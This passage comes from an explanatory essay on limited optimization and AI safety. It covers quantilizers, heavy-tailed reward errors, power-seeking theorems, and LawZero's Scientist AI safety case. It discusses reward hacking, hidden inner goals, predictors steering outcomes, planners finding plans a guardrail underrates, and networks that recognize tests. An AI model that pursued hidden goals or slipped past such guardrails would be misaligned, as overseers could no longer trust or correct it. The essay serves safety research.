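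A quantilizer with a limit of 100 could not do this, because the policy makes those outcomes 100 million times as likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post on the same results, notes that such a cap still produces some true utility when errors are heavy-tailed. The chi-squared divergence, which equals the average density ratio minus one, also distinguishes the two policies. It is 1/q − 1 for a hard quantilizer and about 10,000 for the policy above. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalizes this divergence from a baseline policy. They proved that the penalty limits the gap between estimated and true reward if the two are sufficiently correlated under the baseline, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains.

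The cap helps only while q stays moderate. Kwa and colleagues also analysed selection of everything above a threshold, which is what a hard quantilizer does. If X is independent of V and has a much heavier tail, the average true utility returns to its base value as the threshold rises. A small example shows how. Half of all plans are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). The errors either have the heavy tail above, with a minimum of 1, or follow a standard normal distribution:

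| Fraction of plans kept, q | Share of good plans, heavy-tailed errors | Share of good plans, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.625 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.011 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 0.0001 | 0.505 | 0.99 |

Stricter selection keeps helping when errors are normally distributed. When errors are heavy-tailed, the plans at the very top are there because of large errors, which good and bad plans are almost equally likely to have.

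Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary model-written texts looked roughly normally distributed. A search for adversarial texts found higher scores, but the texts were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. So not every reward model has catastrophic heavy tails. The team warns that rewards based on real-world outcomes may be different, and that errors are unlikely to be independent of true utility. A bounded reward prevents the KL failure, but the top of a quantilizer's ranking can still fill up with overestimates, because the ranking depends only on order.

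### Power-seeking without maximization

Quantilizing leaves some tendencies associated with maximizers in place. Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many ways of choosing favour outcomes that keep options open, which is what they mean by power. In their example, a simplified game of Pac-Man, going left leads to death and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple.

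There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A maximizer goes right in four of them. An agent that picks outcomes in proportion to exp(utility), as a GFlowNet might, strongly favours going right in the same four. An agent that picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3 always goes right in two cases and is equally likely to go either way in the other four, so it never prefers death.

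The general theorem concerns a small set of outcomes A and a larger set B that contains n copies of A. Rearranging a utility function's values among the outcomes can make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A, or the reverse. For every utility function, at least n times as many rearrangements favor B as favor A. This holds for maximizing, minimizing, exponential weights, best-of-k, satisficing (picking at random above a threshold) and quantilizing.

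The theorem has restrictive conditions. For quantilizing, the base distribution must be uniform over the available outcomes, and swapping A with any of its copies must leave the set of options unchanged. The theorem also counts rearrangements of a utility function, and these may not be representative of the utilities designers choose. Turner and Tadepalli note that their result does not prove that anyone will build a power-seeking AI. They also consider it less worrying if a rearrangement changes only an agent's immediate actions, not the final outcomes.

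This result depends mostly on the uniform base, so the theorem is a strong argument against using one but a much weaker argument against a trusted base. In the Pac-Man example, symmetry means that any of these procedures, averaged over the six orders, chooses survival two-thirds of the time, as does a uniform random draw. A quantilizer therefore reproduces, on average, the share of power-seeking outcomes in its base. If γ consists of ordinary human plans and one in 10,000 involves seizing control of something, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that share to at most 1%.

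### The cost in performance

Shah and colleagues object that a quantilizer restricts all of an agent's planning, harmful or not. They expect this to reduce performance significantly and conclude that the method will not be worth the loss. They do see the appeal of limited optimization, since it could prevent an agent from exploiting a flawed reward even if nobody detects the flaw during training.

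They cite no measurement of this drawback, and they acknowledge that most of the methods they group under limited optimization have not been tested in frontier systems. The exception is the method in *MONA*, which trains an agent over short horizons and uses an overseer's approval instead of long-term results.

The size of the loss depends on the task. If utility estimates are accurate and normally distributed under γ, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, more than half of the 4.9 averaged by the best of a million base plans. But if only one base plan in a billion solves a problem, the same quantilizer solves it at most once in ten million tries. For such tasks, which include many of the discoveries people hope AI will make, the objection seems right. A more capable base would help, but it is unclear where trusted distributions come from, a question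 *Embedded Agency* raises.

The best reply questions the comparison with a maximizer. Performance on a flawed reward isn't the performance that anyone wants, and in the experiments on reward models the true gain often peaked at moderate pressure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take this argument furthest. They study an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes. A safe reward must carry a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants, and their bound on that amount is

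(1/p) × KL(v‖u).

Here p is a capable agent's best chance, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any particular outcome. The KL term compares a coin flip with probability v, the safety threshold on a scale up to 1, to one with probability u, which is slightly above the value an agent gets by maximizing an arbitrary reward. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 2.3 billion bits. The result assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version for groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would usually remain very large.

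In the same setting, Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, some reward function and some positive amount of KL-limited optimization do better than an agent that knows nothing. Fully optimizing a reward with so little information can be catastrophic, so an intermediate amount beats both extremes. The law does not guarantee a large gain or provide a way to find the right amount. The base policies are also uninformed ones, which are harmless but nearly useless. The researchers concede that limiting an agent's capabilities also limits the value it can produce.

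Their argument and DeepMind's are compatible, because limited optimization can be much worse than maximizing a correct reward and still be better than maximizing a wrong one. Which comparison applies depends on how accurate the reward is for plans that the base rarely produces, where developers have the least data.

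## Whether training to match a distribution avoids hidden goals

The optimization pressure described so far comes from choices people make around a sampler, but it could also come from inside the network. A sampler that draws plans at the right frequencies on every task its developers test might do so by running an internal search. That search might be directed at a goal that nobody chose and that affects the plans only on other tasks. Researchers call such a process an inner optimizer. Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent GFlowNets, argues that training a network to match a distribution makes a harmful inner optimizer unlikely.

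### One correct answer

Reward maximization often has many solutions. If four plans have rewards 1, 2, 4 and 4, a network earns the maximum reward by always picking the third plan, always picking the fourth, or mixing the two. A hidden preference for the fourth plan does not lower the reward, so training does not penalize it. A proportional sampler has to draw each of the two best plans with probability 4/11, and any preference between them produces a positive loss.

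In *AI Scientists* (2023), Bengio proposed building AI from two networks. One would draw theories in proportion to their posterior probability given the data, and the other would learn from it to answer questions by averaging over the theories. Two of the four examples he cited were GFlowNets, including the causal-diagram sampler by Deleu and colleagues. He wrote that larger networks with longer training are guaranteed to converge to the Bayesian answers, but the convergence proofs for GFlowNets require good coverage and a network flexible enough to represent the target distribution.

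*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio and others, argues that because the training objective has a single optimal solution, more computing power should bring the network closer to it and make the system safer and more accurate.

The single solution is a distribution, which many different networks can produce, and some of them may run a search internally. At the exact optimum this doesn't affect the output, because all of these networks give the same probabilities on every input. It is harder to say what happens before training reaches the optimum.

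### LawZero's safety case

In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, published a formal version of the argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which combines a broad prior over causal models of the world with a fixed dataset.

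Most text enters the dataset as a record that somebody wrote it, and only measurements, proofs and program outputs enter as facts. The Predictor therefore has to explain why people write what they write, which is meant to stop it from imitating their goals. Separate code, the scaffold, handles any actions and uses the Predictor as a guardrail, withholding an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

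The design does not depend on GFlowNets, because it allows any training objective whose only minimum is the posterior. Bengio and colleagues mention GFlowNet research only by citing Deleu's causal-diagram sampler and the language-model tuning by Hu, Jain and colleagues. A balance loss could in principle train the Explainer, which samples statements that might explain an observation, but the paper does not specify a loss.

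#### Consequence-invariance

Training is consequence-invariant if it never rewards, penalizes or selects a network for the real or predicted effects of its answers on the world. This rules out choosing between saved versions of a network by how well they performed after release. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but the training signal comes only from the fixed data and the prior.

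Accuracy alone would not prevent a predictor from steering outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the move. If the predictor announces any probability between 25% and 75% for an upward move, that becomes the actual probability. The predictor could announce 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above 5. Its forecasts would be perfectly accurate and would keep the number near 5.

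The formal definition excludes this predictor by symmetry. The prior does not distinguish up from down, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pulls the number towards 5 must pull it equally towards −5. A pull towards 0 is still allowed because its mirror image is identical. The safety case requires only the training process to have this symmetry, and a trained network can break it through ordinary errors.

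#### The bound

Bengio and colleagues call a network dangerous if releasing its guarded answers raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They sort networks into bands by training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when the weights are random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. At every stage of training,

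probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R.

The bound holds because the dangerous share within each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. Nobody has measured R or C, but if R were 10⁻¹² and C were a million, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one example, for serious harm to occur, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail has to miss the danger in 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of networks made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) gives a similar estimate for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, a random player wins with probability 10^−200.

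We can infer little about real networks from these figures because a network's errors share causes. If 1% of networks have a single faulty feature that produces all 10,000 errors, then 1% of networks are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues present the calculation, which assumes independent errors, only as an illustration. They also acknowledge that dangerous networks may be much less rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

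The Go example shows that rarity does not stop training from finding a network either. Networks that win at Go are rare, but training regularly finds them using a signal about who won. The safety case therefore depends heavily on C, and on the claim that training cannot find dangerous networks without a signal about consequences. That claim is reasonable, but the theorem assumes a limit on C instead of deriving one.

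The bound also requires R to be small, meaning that dangerous networks are rare, even among the tiny fraction of random networks that predict as well as a trained one. Sampling from that fraction is far too slow to be practical. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Bengio asked what evil could come from a randomly initialized network. A typical random network has a very high loss, so it falls outside that fraction.

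The case also requires that the prior and the data not favour harmful outcomes, that withholding an answer be the safe choice, and that a guardrail based on the exact posterior be safe enough. A simpler result in the paper, which needs no bound on C, shows that the system becomes safe in the limit if the Predictor converges to the posterior and such a guardrail is safe enough. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

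### What carries over to a sampler of plans

A soft quantilizer trained as a GFlowNet satisfies only part of the argument:

| Step | Predictor | Sampler of plans |
|---|---|---|
| A single correct distribution | The posterior | The base distribution times the smooth weight, divided by Z |
| Keeping human goals out | Text counts as evidence about its writers | The base imitates human plans, including their goals |
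| No training signal from consequences | Required | Violated if the utility estimate predicts a plan's results |
| Random initial weights | Required for the guarantee | Missing if training starts from a language model |

The third row is the most serious problem for the safety case. A sampler of plans learns from estimates of what each plan would achieve, and the safety case depends on excluding that kind of signal. If acquiring resources raises a plan's estimated utility, training favours plans that acquire resources, so there is no longer a reason to expect a small C.

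Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI* (2026) that a model that samples human-like text often behaves like an agent, because humans are agents. Even a sampler that matches its base perfectly therefore reproduces any deception in the base's plans.

LawZero's design has a place for such a sampler. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the component that estimates probabilities must be neutral. They say a separate generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the neutral component checks them. *AI Safety* (2026), an outside description of the design, likewise puts planning in the scaffold. A GFlowNet could then propose plans while a Predictor estimates their usefulness and risk.

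A strong generator might still find plans whose risk the Predictor underestimates. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that no guardrail will be perfect against a fully adversarial planner. He wants to train one network to both generate plans and predict their risk, and to avoid optimizing plans where its estimates of harm are uncertain. That work is at an early stage.

The rejection step from the quantilizer design offers some protection whatever made the network favour a plan, because it limits the plan's probability relative to the base. Suppose that on an untested task the network always proposes one harmful plan with a base probability of 10⁻⁶. With K = 100, the program accepts it once in 10,000 draws. If the program keeps drawing until it accepts something, it will eventually carry out the plan. If it gives up after ten draws, the chance is about 0.1%. The designer therefore has to limit the number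 of draws as well as K.

### Networks that fall short of the optimum

No realistic training run reaches the optimum. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous network must misjudge many safety questions, which raises its loss, and they require training to include a minimum share of such questions. But the increase can be tiny. If safety questions make up 1% of training and the network gets one in 10,000 of them badly wrong, adding 5 to the loss on each, the average loss rises by 0.000005. GFlowNet training overlooks rarely visited modes for the same reason, since errors there add little to the average loss.

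Testing can't rule out a hidden goal, because many different networks behave the same on any finite set of cases. A million random tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about three in a million. The rate could be far higher in deployment if the network can recognize a test.

A reader's comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that several models of the world may fit the data equally well and differ only on things nobody has observed, so an AI could pick whichever suits it. A system that uses the exact posterior avoids this because, as Fornasiere and colleagues explain, it averages over theories that fit equally well instead of choosing one. An imperfect network can still lean towards one of them, and the error won't show up in the data.

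Bengio also concedes that the network may encode beliefs that never appear in its verbal output. When asked which part of the programme might be hardest, he named the risk that statements about unobserved facts drift from their ordinary meaning.

### Search inside an accurate sampler

Some distributions are hard to match without searching. A network that draws independent sets in proportion to exp(size) has to find large ones, and a network that predicts a chess master's moves has to identify good moves. A network with low loss may therefore still contain search.

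The safety case does not require the posterior to exclude models of malicious agents. The posterior can include such models without being malicious itself, just as a detective can work out a burglar's plan without wanting to steal. An inner optimizer is harmful only if it changes the answers, and every such change moves the network away from the posterior. The design also requires the Explainer to state its reasoning in ordinary language and penalizes inconsistent probabilities. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a search process in the weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They again rely on the bound to protect against this, but its C and R have not been measured.

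The reader also questions the line between predicting and acting. A network that rates chess moves becomes a player once someone plays its top-rated moves. One reply in that discussion makes a more modest case for LawZero's approach, arguing that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when its signal depends on outcomes in the world, especially over long periods. A system rewarded for a company's share price over several years is at one extreme, and a system scored directly on its outputs is at the other. A sampler of written plans scored by a simulator falls in between. This reasoning supports a lower estimate of risk than for ordinary reinforcement learning, but not probabilities like 10^−20,000.

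### Influence without a preference

Plans from a sampler with no preferences still change the world when people carry them out, and so do forecasts when people act on them. The guardrail therefore compares the risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer.

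Sometimes several forecasts would each come true if published, as when the forecast itself decides an election. The scaffold then has to choose between them by written rules that outsiders can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that this moves the choice from the Predictor to the scaffold rather than eliminating it.

Small effects can also add up over many answers, as they do over a quantilizer's repeated decisions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on single answers does not guarantee one for the whole deployment, and they leave how to divide a total risk budget to future work.

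### No direct experiments

No published experiment appears to have looked for hidden goals in a GFlowNet or in a network trained as a Scientist AI Predictor. The safety case is entirely theoretical. Accuracy tests on GFlowNets show how far the frequencies of sampled objects are from the target, but not whether a hidden goal caused any of the errors.

The one experiment on LawZero's *Research* page tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed each model's internal activations while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence was affected. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but the models were not trained to match a posterior, and the researchers did not test for goals.

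Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. One would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size. The other would fine-tune an existing model and track whether deception declines as training continues. Fine-tuning costs less but does not keep the mathematical guarantee.

The safety case also proposes testing the bound by training many networks, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous networks in one group would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Small sampling problems allow a more direct check, because a program can compute every object's probability exactly. Researchers could train many samplers on plans that differ in some irrelevant feature, such as whether they give the planner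 more resources, and see whether the errors consistently favour plans with that feature.
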